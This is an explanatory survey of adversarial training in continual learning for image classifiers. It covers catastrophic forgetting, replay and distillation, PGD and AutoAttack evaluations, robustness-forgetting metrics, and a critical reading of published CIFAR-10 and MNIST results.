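# Adversarial training task by task in continual learning, and whether it protects earlier tasks

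## Continual learning, adversarial examples and two ways to corrupt an earlier task

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks, with little or no access to the data of earlier ones. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that the model gets it wrong. In adversarial training, developers attack the training data themselves and train the model on the results, which can make it resist such inputs. Task-by-task adversarial training repeats this for each new task. The question is whether the model keeps the resistance it gained on its first tasks after it learns later ones. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers on small benchmarks.

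### Learning in sequence, and forgetting

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Researchers turn it into a continual learning problem by splitting it into five tasks of two classes each. The usual order is aeroplanes and cars, birds and cats, deer and dogs, frogs and horses, then ships and trucks. The network trains on one pair until it can tell the two classes apart, then moves on to the next pair without access to the earlier images.

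Without precautions, a network that learns a new task rapidly loses what it learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Training on the new task moves the weights to wherever that task's loss is low, which is probably not where the old task needed them. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, recount that researchers in the 1980s expected some forgetting but thought it would be mild. Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the effects of many small weight changes on older tasks would mostly cancel out, but McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 showed that they don't. The same network can learn both tasks if their data arrive mixed together, so lack of capacity doesn't explain the forgetting.

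*Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues, 2020) measured the damage on the five CIFAR-10 tasks with a ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained from scratch. After the last task, which was telling ships from trucks, the network picked the right class out of ten for 19.62 percent of test images. A network that got nearly every ship and truck right and everything else wrong would score about the same. Given the pair of classes each image came from, the network scored 61.02 percent, but guessing between two classes would score 50. If its accuracy on the last task was about 98 percent, its accuracy on the other four averaged about 52 percent, only slightly better than guessing.

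Those two scores come from the same kind of training, but the network gets different information at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) sorts continual learning problems by the information available at test time.

In the task-incremental setting, the model receives each input together with the identity of its task. If the input is a photo of a bird from the second task, the model only has to choose between bird and cat. This is the easiest setting. In principle, using a separate network for each task would prevent forgetting, so the challenge is to share what the tasks have in common.

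In the domain-incremental setting, every task has the same possible answers and only the inputs change. In a typical benchmark, the model classifies images of the ten handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, rotated by a different angle in each task. The model isn't given the task an image belongs to and doesn't need to infer it.

In the class-incremental setting, the model must choose among all the classes it has seen so far without being told the task. It has to tell birds from aeroplanes even though no training batch contained both. This is the hardest of the settings, and the 19.62 percent score is for this setting.

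### Ways to limit forgetting

One approach charges the network for changing weights that mattered before. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced the best-known version, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k F_k\,\big(\theta_k - \theta_k^{\text{old}}\big)^2$$

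Here $\theta_k$ is the current value of weight $k$, $\theta_k^{\text{old}}$ is its value after the old task, $F_k$ estimates how much the weight mattered to that task, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the old task relative to the new one. They compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value and is stiffer for the weights that mattered most to the old task.

Replay stores a small number of examples from earlier tasks in a memory buffer and mixes them into the training batches of each new task. The loss on the stored examples is added to the loss on the new ones.

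Distillation trains the new model to reproduce an earlier model's outputs, usually its logits, which are the scores a classifier gives each class before it turns them into probabilities. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) compares the two models' outputs on the new task's images, so it needs no stored data. Other methods compare them on images stored in a buffer.

Joint training, on the data of all tasks at once, breaks the rules of continual learning. It serves as the upper reference point. The final accuracies that Buzzega and colleagues obtained on the five CIFAR-10 tasks, in percent, give a sense of scale:

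| Method | Class-incremental | Task-incremental |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.62 | 61.02 |
| Online EWC (one running penalty) | 19.49 | 68.29 |
| Replay, 200 stored images | 44.79 | 91.19 |
| Replay with distillation (DER++), 200 stored images | 64.88 | 91.92 |
| Replay, 5,120 stored images | 82.47 | 96.98 |
| Joint training | 92.20 | 98.31 |

Replaying 200 images, well under one percent of the training set, works far better than the weight penalty. *IDER* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar figures, with 44.46 percent for class-incremental replay with 200 images and 91.93 percent for joint training.

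EWC does work in easier settings. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025), a replication that reuses the original paper's title, found that EWC clearly reduced forgetting on scrambled and rotated digits, though it slightly impaired new learning. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues, 2026) gives a structural reason for EWC's failure in the class-incremental column. All classes share one output layer there, so training on a bird photo raises the bird score and pushes the aeroplane score down. The direction of that push varies from photo to photo. EWC's penalty depends only on the weights and gives the same correction for all photos, so it can't cancel the push, however good the estimates $F_k$ are.

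How well distillation protects earlier tasks depends heavily on the setting. In the class-incremental test of Buzzega and colleagues, LwF scored 19.61 percent, no better than training without protection. In a two-task version of CIFAR-10 in *Lost or Hidden?* (2026), however, first-task accuracy fell only from 91.36 to 90.82 percent with LwF, compared with 93.30 to 66.94 percent with plain training. EWC lost 26 points in that experiment, about as much as plain training. But its first-task accuracy was only 72.34 percent to begin with, when it had no earlier task to protect, so its training settings probably differed and the comparison may be unfair to EWC.

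### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

Every figure so far is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. An attacker can lower the network's accuracy by altering images too slightly for a person to notice.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained this vulnerability with simple arithmetic. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$. An attacker who can change each input by at most $\epsilon$ can shift the score by $\epsilon m n$ by choosing the harmful direction for each one. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. With $\epsilon$ at 8/255, each value changes by at most about 3 percent of its range, but the score can shift by about 96 times the average weight size. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues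 argued that they behave enough like them for the same attack to work.

The limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. A budget of 8/255, common for CIFAR-10, lets the attacker change each colour value of each pixel by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. An altered image $z$ counts as an adversarial example for a correctly classified image $x$ if $z$ is a valid image within $\epsilon$ of $x$ and the network assigns it a different class. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

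The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same 2014 paper, is the cheapest attack. It computes how the loss $L$ changes with each pixel value and moves every one by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

On MNIST digits, with a large budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, FGSM fooled one network on 89.4 percent of test images. Training the same kind of network on clean and attacked digits, weighted equally, reduced that to 17.9 percent. Networks trained with random noise of the same size still failed on 86 to 90 percent of the attacked digits, because random changes mostly cancel out and rarely give the network a hard case.

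Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time. Whenever a step leaves the permitted region around the original image, a projection $\Pi$ brings it back:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued for PGD as the standard test. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that a network that withstood PGD would withstand any gradient-based attack.

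PGD, as people actually run it, can overstate a network's robustness. Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that a badly chosen step size or an overconfident network can make the attack stall. When a network puts nearly all its probability on one class, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant produces this effect without changing any of the network's decisions, so the network can look robust without being any harder to fool.

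Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the decision, and the fourth, Square Attack, queries the network without using gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten points. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has adopted AutoAttack as its standard evaluation. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes the leaderboard as covering more than 120 defence models.

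The choice of attack matters just as much in continual learning, so a robust accuracy is hard to interpret unless the attack is named. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a network on the five CIFAR-10 tasks with adversarial training and replay. Its robust accuracy was 36.83 percent under PGD and 16.71 percent under AutoAttack, at the same budget of 8/255.

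### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem with another inside it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The goal is to find the weights $\theta$ that minimize the worst loss any permitted change $\delta$ can cause for each image, averaged over images $x$ and their correct labels $y$ from the data $D$. The set $S$ contains the permitted changes, for instance all those that alter each pixel value by at most 8/255. The attacker solves the inner "max", and the trainer solves the outer "min".

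In practice, the trainer uses PGD on each batch to search for the worst changes against the current weights, then takes an ordinary training step to lower the loss on the altered images with their correct labels. By Danskin's theorem, a step computed at the exact worst case also helps minimize the worst-case loss. Neural networks violate the theorem's assumptions and PGD only approximates the worst case, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily.

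Their CIFAR-10 network, trained against seven PGD steps, reached 87.3 percent clean accuracy and 45.8 percent under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reached 95.2 percent clean accuracy with ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points. Training also failed in two ways. Networks trained on FGSM examples at a large budget learned to handle FGSM but had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class, although they could learn the clean task well. Robust classification takes more capacity than ordinary classification, which matters when five tasks have to share one network.

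### Two ways to corrupt an earlier task

Suppose a network has been trained on all its tasks, and an attacker wants it to fail on aeroplanes, a class from the first task. They could do this in two quite different ways.

An attacker can wait until training is over, then alter the pixels of an aeroplane photo, within the budget, so that the network classifies it as a ship. Security researchers call this evasion. It doesn't change the network's weights, so the network still recognises the unaltered photo if it did before. In *Susceptibility of Continual Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, Khan, Zaidi and colleagues (2023) tested FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks on seven continual learning methods across all three settings. The methods included EWC, LwF and iCaRL, which combines replay with distillation. Khan and colleagues report that they could cause any class, from an old task or the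 current one, to be misclassified as a class of their choosing from another task.

The attacker can also poison the training data of a later task, for example by adding altered or mislabelled images to the frogs and horses, without touching the aeroplane images. Training on this data changes the weights so that the network forgets the aeroplanes or classifies them as the attacker wants. A model that keeps learning is an attractive target because every new task brings new training data. Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020), in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, point out that protection against forgetting can even help the attacker, because EWC preserves a planted association along with everything else the network has learned.

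Adversarial training was designed for evasion attacks. Its min-max formula lets the attacker control only $\delta$ and assumes that the labels $y$ are correct and the data $D$ have not been tampered with. A poisoner changes $y$ or $D$, which the formula doesn't model. Running PGD on a mislabelled image of a frog and training on the result may well increase the damage, because the network then learns the wrong label for a whole neighbourhood of images around the original.

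Even against evasion, the formula covers only the data in $D$. While the network trains on frogs and horses, the inner attack alters only those images, and the loss includes attacked aeroplanes from the first task only if a buffer has kept some. Resistance on the first task can therefore decline even if no one tampers with anything. Bai and colleagues named this robustness forgetting. After training on a later task, the network misclassifies attacked images it used to recognise.

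## Measuring robustness on earlier tasks, and its level without a defence

To test whether a network is still robust on an early task, researchers must attack the network on that task just after it learns it and again after it learns later tasks. They record the results in a table, where RA(i, j) is the robust accuracy on task j after the network has learned task i. For the five CIFAR-10 tasks, RA(1, 1) is the share of aeroplane and car photos that the network gets right under attack just after training on them. RA(5, 1) is the same share after the network has trained on all five tasks, the last of which is ships and trucks.

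### Three averages

Papers usually condense this table into one or two averages. With $T$ tasks, final average accuracy (FAA) is the mean of the last row:

$$\text{FAA} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} RA(T,j)$$

Forgetting compares each earlier task's final value with the best value it reached before the last task:

$$\text{Forgetting} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{i<T} RA(i,j) - RA(T,j)\Big)$$

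Mi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, report this pair for clean and attacked images alike. Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training*, use robust backward transfer (R-BWT) instead, which starts from the value just after the network learned the task:

$$\text{R-BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\big(RA(T,j) - RA(j,j)\big)$$

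A loss of robustness makes forgetting positive and R-BWT negative. Apart from the sign, the two measures agree unless robust accuracy on a task rises for a while during training on later tasks. Both leave out the last task because no later training could have reduced robustness on it.

Here is an invented example with two networks and three tasks, in percent:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
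| Network A, after task 1 | 60 | | |
| Network A, after task 2 | 15 | 60 | |
| Network A, after task 3 | 5 | 10 | 60 |
| Network B, after task 1 | 28 | | |
| Network B, after task 2 | 30 | 30 | |
| Network B, after task 3 | 24 | 26 | 25 |

Both networks have a final average of 25 percent. Network A gets nearly all of it from the task it has just learned. Its forgetting is 52.5 points, the mean of 55 and 50, and its R-BWT is −52.5. Network B never becomes very robust, but it keeps most of the robustness it gains. Its forgetting is 5 points, and its R-BWT is −4 rather than −5 because its accuracy on task 1 rose from 28 to 30 before it fell.

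A third network, C, that scores 0 in every cell would have a forgetting of 0, the best of the three, because it had no robustness to lose.

Mi and colleagues report a real result close to network C. They combined replay with several kinds of adversarial training on the five CIFAR-10 tasks. With 200 stored images, the SCORE variant had the lowest class-incremental forgetting under attack, 18.96 points, which their table marks in bold as the best. Its final average was 2.40 percent under PGD and 0.93 percent under AutoAttack.

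### What the averages leave out

Cho and colleagues trained a real pair of networks resembling A and B on the five CIFAR-10 tasks, without a memory buffer. The final average accuracy under PGD was 16.30 percent with plain adversarial training and 15.85 percent with a version of LwF combined with adversarial training. The R-BWT figures were −72.36 and −34.05, so the LwF network seems to have lost less than half as much robustness on earlier tasks.

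Part of that gap exists because the LwF network was less robust on the earlier tasks to begin with. Its final average over five tasks was 15.85 percent, so the first four had at most about 79 points left between them. Adding back the reported losses shows that those four tasks averaged at most about 54 percent when they were new. The same arithmetic gives at least 72 percent for plain adversarial training. The diagonal of the table, RA(j, j), would have shown these starting levels directly.

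Clean accuracy should also be reported with these figures. An image that the network gets wrong without any attack also counts as a failure under attack, so ordinary forgetting lowers robust accuracy. The plainly trained network classified 18.98 percent of unaltered images correctly and 16.30 percent of attacked ones, so about 86 percent of its correct answers survived the attack. It was quite robust on the few images it still recognised. For the LwF network, which had 40.24 percent clean accuracy, about 39 percent of correct answers survived.

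In the class-incremental setting, robust accuracy on the first task would probably fall even if the network forgot nothing. After the first CIFAR-10 task the network chooses between two classes, but after the fifth it chooses among ten, so the attacker has nine wrong answers to aim for instead of one. Mi and colleagues' results for joint adversarial training give an idea of the size of this effect. Networks that learned all ten classes at once scored 50.93 percent under PGD when they had to choose among all ten, and 74.63 percent when they only had to choose between the two classes in the image's pair. Forgetting can't explain that difference, because joint training has no earlier tasks to forget.

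### Continual learners without a defence

Mi and colleagues also attacked networks that had never seen an adversarial example in training. They used 20 steps of PGD, with a budget of 8/255. These are the final averages on the five CIFAR-10 tasks, in percent:

| Method, no adversarial training | Class-incremental, clean | Class-incremental, PGD | Task-incremental, clean | Task-incremental, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
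| No protection against forgetting | 19.66 | 5.17 | 66.84 | 4.44 |
| Replay, 200 stored images | 48.80 | 0.27 | 92.89 | 0.01 |
| Replay with distillation (DER++), 200 stored images | 65.55 | 0.24 | 92.11 | 0.22 |
| Replay, 5,120 stored images | 83.34 | 0.08 | 96.84 | 0.06 |
| Joint training | 91.81 | 0.00 | 98.17 | 0.00 |

Without adversarial training, even a network that remembers earlier tasks well gets almost everything wrong under attack. Joint training, which learns all the tasks together, scored 0.00 percent under attack in both settings, so learning in sequence doesn't cause the vulnerability.

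The 5.17 percent in the first row is odd because it belongs to the network that retained earlier tasks worst. That network also showed 33 points of forgetting under attack, so its best accuracies under attack on earlier tasks must have averaged at least 33 percent. It may have had some real resistance while it only had to tell two classes apart, or it may have been so overconfident that PGD stalled, a problem Croce and Hein described. Mi and colleagues report only PGD for these networks, so their figures can't show which explanation is right. Bai and colleagues ran both attacks on an undefended iCaRL network, and its accuracy fell from 1.00 percent under PGD to 0.00 percent under AutoAttack.

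Methods that protect old tasks might even make a network easier to attack. *SHIELD* (2025) reports that Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning* with projection, which only allows weight changes that leave earlier tasks' outputs nearly untouched. Such a difference between undefended networks would be hard to detect in a test at 8/255, because they all score close to zero.

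### Khan and colleagues on old and new tasks

In a study first posted in 2022 and revised in 2023, Khan and colleagues examined whether old tasks are easier to attack than new ones. They used MNIST digits and no adversarial training. In the task-incremental setting, the networks learned five pairs of digits. In the class-incremental setting, the networks started with two digits and added one at a time, for nine tasks. For the domain-incremental setting, Khan and colleagues mention scrambled digits in one place and two tasks of five digits each in another.

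Of their three attacks, Carlini-Wagner searches for the smallest change that produces the mistake. Each attack had an untargeted version, which succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, and a targeted version, which requires a particular one. They repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds for the main tables and averaged 10 runs for the plots of individual classes.

Their main new observation is that older tasks were easier to attack than recent ones. They worry that an attacker could use this to plant "false memories" in tasks the network learned long ago.

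The finding is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. If a network has partly forgotten a task, its accuracy on that task under attack will be lower even if the attack works no better than before. Forgetting can't fully explain the result in the task-incremental setting, where five of the seven methods kept average clean accuracy above 98 percent. But some digits are also easier to confuse than others, and Khan and colleagues don't report trying different task orders. They also don't state the perturbation budget, and any classifier fails if the budget is large enough.

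The figures under attack in their tables make much more sense as the accuracy that remained than as reductions in accuracy, which is how the captions describe them. For iCaRL in the class-incremental setting, clean accuracy is 90.4 percent, and the entries for the untargeted attacks are 0.5 for FGSM, 3.7 for PGD and 0.1 for Carlini-Wagner. If these were reductions, the attacks would have done almost nothing, which would contradict the whole paper.

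The targeted Carlini-Wagner entry of 10.0 supports this reading. If an attacker makes the network classify every image as a 3, the network is right only on the real 3s, which are about one image in ten. The domain-incremental table also appears to report remaining accuracy, with entries between 0.0 and 1.0 percent for untargeted FGSM.

The task-incremental figures don't make sense either as remaining accuracy or as reductions in accuracy. EWC has 98.5 percent clean accuracy there, and its entry for the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack is also 98.5. As remaining accuracy, this would mean that the attack had no effect. As a reduction, it would mean that accuracy fell to zero, which is more believable. But then EWC's entries for FGSM, 23.6 untargeted and 32.0 targeted, would mean that the attack did more damage when it had to produce one particular answer than when any wrong answer would do.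 Most of the other methods show the same pattern, which is the opposite of what one would expect. The class-incremental and domain-incremental results are clear enough, but the task-incremental figures are hard to use.

Khan and colleagues propose adding adversarial training to each task's training phase, alongside ordinary training. They hope this would protect old tasks from false memories, but they leave testing it to future work.

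### Weak attacks and small budgets

One network from Bai and colleagues scored 36.83 percent under PGD but only 16.71 percent under AutoAttack. The PGD test was easy because it used the same attack as the network's training, with the same seven steps of 2/255.

The choice of attack can also change which method looks best. Bai and colleagues tried several ways of choosing or blending training images. Under PGD, storing images close to the decision boundary gave 36.91 percent, and blending random pairs of images gave 33.11 percent. Under AutoAttack, storing boundary images gave 10.88 percent, the worst result among their adversarially trained networks, and blending did best, with 20.36 percent.

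A small budget also makes a network look more robust. Goodfellow and colleagues calculate that the shift an attacker can cause is proportional to $\epsilon$, so a budget of 2/255 allows a quarter of the shift that 8/255 does. Robust accuracies at different budgets therefore aren't comparable. Raising the budget is also a useful check on the attack. At about half the pixel range, an attacker can turn every photo into the same grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If accuracy stays above chance at that budget, the attack is broken.

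### Attacks on the wrong outputs

AutoAttack is supposed to be a stronger test than PGD, so accuracy should be lower under AutoAttack. In Mi and colleagues' class-incremental results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it always is. In their task-incremental results, however, accuracy is higher under AutoAttack in 25 of 28 rows. The difference is small on CIFAR-10. For example, replay with adversarial training and 200 stored images keeps 44.69 percent accuracy under AutoAttack and 44.30 percent under PGD. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes in ten tasks, the difference reaches seven points, with one SCORE network keeping 11.97 percent under AutoAttack and 4.88 percent under PGD.

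The attack may have targeted different outputs from those that counted in the test. This is a better explanation than random variation between training runs, which is unlikely to produce such a regular pattern. Mi and colleagues' networks have one output layer for all tasks, but in the task-incremental test of a bird photo, only the bird and cat scores count. An attack on all ten outputs might stop as soon as "frog" has the highest score, even if the bird score is still higher than the cat score. The test would then count the photo as correctly classified.

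AutoAttack stops working on an image once it has changed the predicted class, while ordinary PGD uses all its steps, so this mistake would affect AutoAttack more. The gap should also grow with the number of irrelevant classes, and it is larger on CIFAR-100, which has 90, than on CIFAR-10, which has 8.

The paper's *Supplementary Materials* give the budget, the number of PGD steps and the make-up of AutoAttack, but not which outputs the main task-incremental tests attacked, so this remains a guess. If it's right, the true task-incremental robustness is lower than the figures in both columns, and an attack restricted to the current task's outputs would show this.

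A similar problem probably affects a test that Mi and colleagues call adaptive, in which the attacker takes the defence into account. Their method adjusts the logits during training, and the adaptive attack makes the same adjustment while it searches for adversarial examples. Knowing the defence should make the attack stronger, but it was weaker than the ordinary version in all four class-incremental comparisons. On CIFAR-10 with 200 stored images, accuracy was 41.76 percent under the adaptive version of AutoAttack and 18.35 percent under the ordinary one.

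Mi and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment weakens the attack and suspect that it makes the attack overfit, but there may be a simpler reason. In the preprint version, Mi, Tang and colleagues (2023) explain that the network doesn't adjust its logits at test time, so the adaptive attack targeted a different classifier from the one being tested. The ordinary attack targeted the right one, so 18.35 percent is the figure to use.

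The supplement also includes RayS, an attack that uses only the network's decisions, not its gradients. For replay with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, and 200 stored images, the supplement reports a "defense success rate" of 7.55 percent under RayS, against 15.53 percent robust accuracy under AutoAttack. If the two measures mean the same thing, the attack with much less information did more damage, which is a typical sign of misleading gradients. But with 5,120 stored images, the figure was slightly higher under RayS than under AutoAttack, at 17.90 against 16.18 percent.

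Cho and colleagues have one strange result of their own, on photos of house numbers with 500 stored images. Accuracy was higher under AutoAttack (19.07 percent) than under PGD (18.27 percent) in the class-incremental setting, where irrelevant outputs can't be the reason. A simple safeguard is to count an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack.

### Reimplemented baselines and noisy averages

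A new method looks better when it is compared with a badly tuned baseline. Cho and colleagues rebuilt the adversarially trained iCaRL baseline from Bai and colleagues' paper because no code was available. They used the same type of network and the same 2,000 stored images. Their version reached 25.87 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with the published 16.71 percent, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 57.78 percent compared with 60.36 percent.

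The two versions differ in that Bai and colleagues applied distillation to attacked images, while Cho and colleagues applied it to clean ones. The difference matters a great deal for any comparison. Cho and colleagues' own method, FLAIR, reached 27.65 percent, which is 11 points better than the published baseline but less than 2 points better than the rebuilt one. To their credit, they used the rebuilt one in their main comparison.

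Forgetting can also vary a lot from one training run to the next. For X-DER, an extension of DER++, with adversarial training and 200 stored images, Mi and colleagues report an average of 27.84 points of class-incremental forgetting under attack. The main paper gives a spread of 4.16 points, but the supplement gives 17.33 for what appears to be the same experiment. If the true spread is near 17.33, a difference of ten points between two methods could easily be due to chance, since each method was run only three times.

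## The basic procedure and its computing cost

Task-by-task adversarial training puts an attack inside the ordinary continual learning loop. Suppose the third CIFAR-10 task arrives, with deer and dogs. The trainer starts from the weights the network had after birds and cats, then repeats these steps for each batch:

1. Draw a batch of deer and dog photos.
2. If there is a memory buffer, draw a batch of stored aeroplanes, cars, birds and cats too.
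3. Run PGD on all of these photos against the current weights.
4. Update the weights to lower the loss on the attacked photos, with their correct labels.

The trainer then stores a few of the deer and dog photos, discards the rest and moves on to frogs and horses. Bai and colleagues keep the photos closest to the average of their class. Their buffer holds 2,000 photos however many classes there are, so it has room for 1,000 per class after the first task and 200 per class after the fifth.

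Without a buffer, the loss for task $t$ is the min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues with the current task's data $D_t$ in place of the full data. A buffer $M$ adds a second term of the same form for the stored examples:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_t}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim M}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

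Here the set of stored photos counts as much as the set of new ones, however small the stored set is. The trainer can instead pool the two sets and draw batches from the mixture. With 2,000 stored and 10,000 new photos, the stored set then gets a sixth of the weight.

Cho and colleagues tried both pooling and separate terms on CIFAR-10. With 2,000 stored photos, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 23.86 percent with pooling and 23.85 percent with separate terms. With 500, it was 19.30 percent with pooling and 17.71 percent with separate terms. The weighting doesn't seem to matter much, although the two versions also filled their buffers differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

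### Whether to attack stored photos afresh

Bai et al., Mi et al. and Cho et al. all attack the stored photos again each time they replay them. Replaying the photos unaltered would save time, but then training would not directly maintain the network's resistance to attacks on aeroplanes.

Another option is to attack each photo once and store the result. That adversarial example would be computed against the model's weights at that point, and it might no longer fool the model after further training. All three groups chose to compute new attacks, so their results don't show how much robustness would be lost with the options that need less computing.

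Fresh attacks also add some variety to a small buffer, which the network trains on repeatedly. Mi and colleagues train for 50 epochs per task, with buffers as small as 200 photos. If each replay batch is as large as the batch of new photos, the network trains on each deer photo 50 times and each stored aeroplane photo about 2,500 times during the third task.

### Whether the attack may aim at old classes

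An attack on a deer photo raises the score of some wrong class. In the class-incremental setting, that class could be "dog" or just as easily "aeroplane". Cho and colleagues point out that attacks often raise the score of an old class, which the update then has to lower again. Mi and colleagues give their networks outputs for all ten classes from the start, so an attack could even raise the score of "ship" before the network has seen a ship.

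The trainer could restrict the attack to the current task's classes. This suits the task-incremental setting, where the network only has to tell deer from dogs. In the class-incremental setting, the network also has to tell deer from classes in other tasks, but it is never trained on deer photos altered to be classified as "aeroplane".

*Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness through Adversarial Training in Class Incremental Continual Learning* describes a different approach, in which an auxiliary network undergoes adversarial training on the current task and the main network trains on the resulting adversarial examples. If the auxiliary network only has outputs for the current classes, its attacks can't directly target old classes. The attacks may also be weaker against the main network, since they are computed against the auxiliary one.

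The trainer can also change the loss instead of the attack, so that new photos affect only the scores of new classes. Cho and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 without a buffer. R-BWT, the average change in robust accuracy on earlier tasks, improved from −72.36 to −53.34 points. But final accuracy under PGD fell from 16.30 to 11.07 percent, perhaps because nothing in this loss trains the network to score "deer" above "aeroplane" for a deer photo. When they added distillation on the old classes' scores, accuracy under PGD rose to 16.60 percent and R-BWT improved to −28.41. Separating the scores therefore helps, but mainly when combined with a method that preserves the old classes' scores.

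### Whether distillation uses clean or attacked photos

In distillation, the trainer can choose whether the new model and the old one receive clean or attacked photos. If both receive clean photos, the new model learns to copy the old model's answers on clean photos only. If the new model receives an attacked photo and the old model receives the clean original, the new model is trained to give the old model's answer to the clean photo even under attack. If both receive attacked photos, the new model learns to copy the old model's behaviour under attack, including its mistakes.

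Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) made the most direct comparison in *Queried Unlabeled Data Improves and Robustifies Class-Incremental Learning*, distilling on extra unlabelled photos. When both the old and new models received clean photos, robust accuracy under PGD averaged 10.81 percent over the five CIFAR-10 tasks. When the new model received attacked photos instead, the average was 21.67 percent, and clean accuracy also rose by 11 points. The gain came entirely from the first three tasks. Robust accuracy rose from 4.10 to 21.00 percent on the first task but fell from 24.20 to 16.30 percent on the last.

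When Cho and colleagues distilled on the new task's own photos without a buffer, attacking the photos made almost no difference. Accuracy under PGD was 16.31 percent when both models received clean photos, 16.33 percent when only the new model received attacked photos, and 16.19 percent when both did. R-BWT was about −72 in each case. All three versions used an ordinary classification loss over all the classes, which lowers the old classes' scores while distillation acts to preserve them. That conflict probably outweighed any effect of the choice of photos.

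The kind of photo may matter too. Chen and colleagues chose unlabelled photos that resembled the old classes, and a model's outputs on a photo of something like an aeroplane probably reveal more about how it recognises aeroplanes than its outputs on a photo of a deer.

Results with iCaRL don't clearly favour either choice. Cho and colleagues' rebuilt iCaRL, which distils on clean photos, scored 25.87 percent under AutoAttack. Their version of Bai and colleagues' method, which gives the new model attacked photos, scored 24.18 percent without image blending. That version also trained on extra copies of new photos that were hard for the network, so the small gap could have another cause.

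### Which training loss to use

Plain adversarial training uses only attacked photos and their labels. TRADES splits the job in two:

$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = \text{CE}\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta\,\text{KL}\big(f(x_{\text{adv}})\,\|\,f(x)\big)$$

The cross-entropy term CE rewards the right label on the clean photo $x$. The KL term measures how much the network's probabilities for the attacked photo $x_{\text{adv}}$ differ from those for the clean one, so it also works on unlabelled photos. Mi et al. and Cho et al. both set $\beta$, the weight of the KL term, to 6.

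MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training) returns to labelled attacked photos and adds a weighted KL term:

$$L_{\text{MART}} = \ell\big(f(x_{\text{adv}}), y\big) + \alpha\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big)\,\text{KL}\big(f(x_{\text{adv}})\,\|\,f(x)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is a form of cross-entropy, $\alpha$ is a fixed weight, and $p_y(x)$ is the probability the network gives the correct class on the clean photo. The extra weight is 0.1 when that probability is 90 percent and 0.7 when it is 30 percent, so consistency counts more in training on photos where the network gives the correct class a low probability.

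Cho and colleagues compared the losses in the class-incremental setting with 2,000 pooled stored photos. These are final averages in percent:

| Loss | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | House numbers, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 52.73 | 23.86 | 7.20 | 18.62 |
| TRADES | 40.29 | 22.03 | 8.68 | 16.70 |
| MART | 51.08 | 26.09 | 8.18 | 19.89 |

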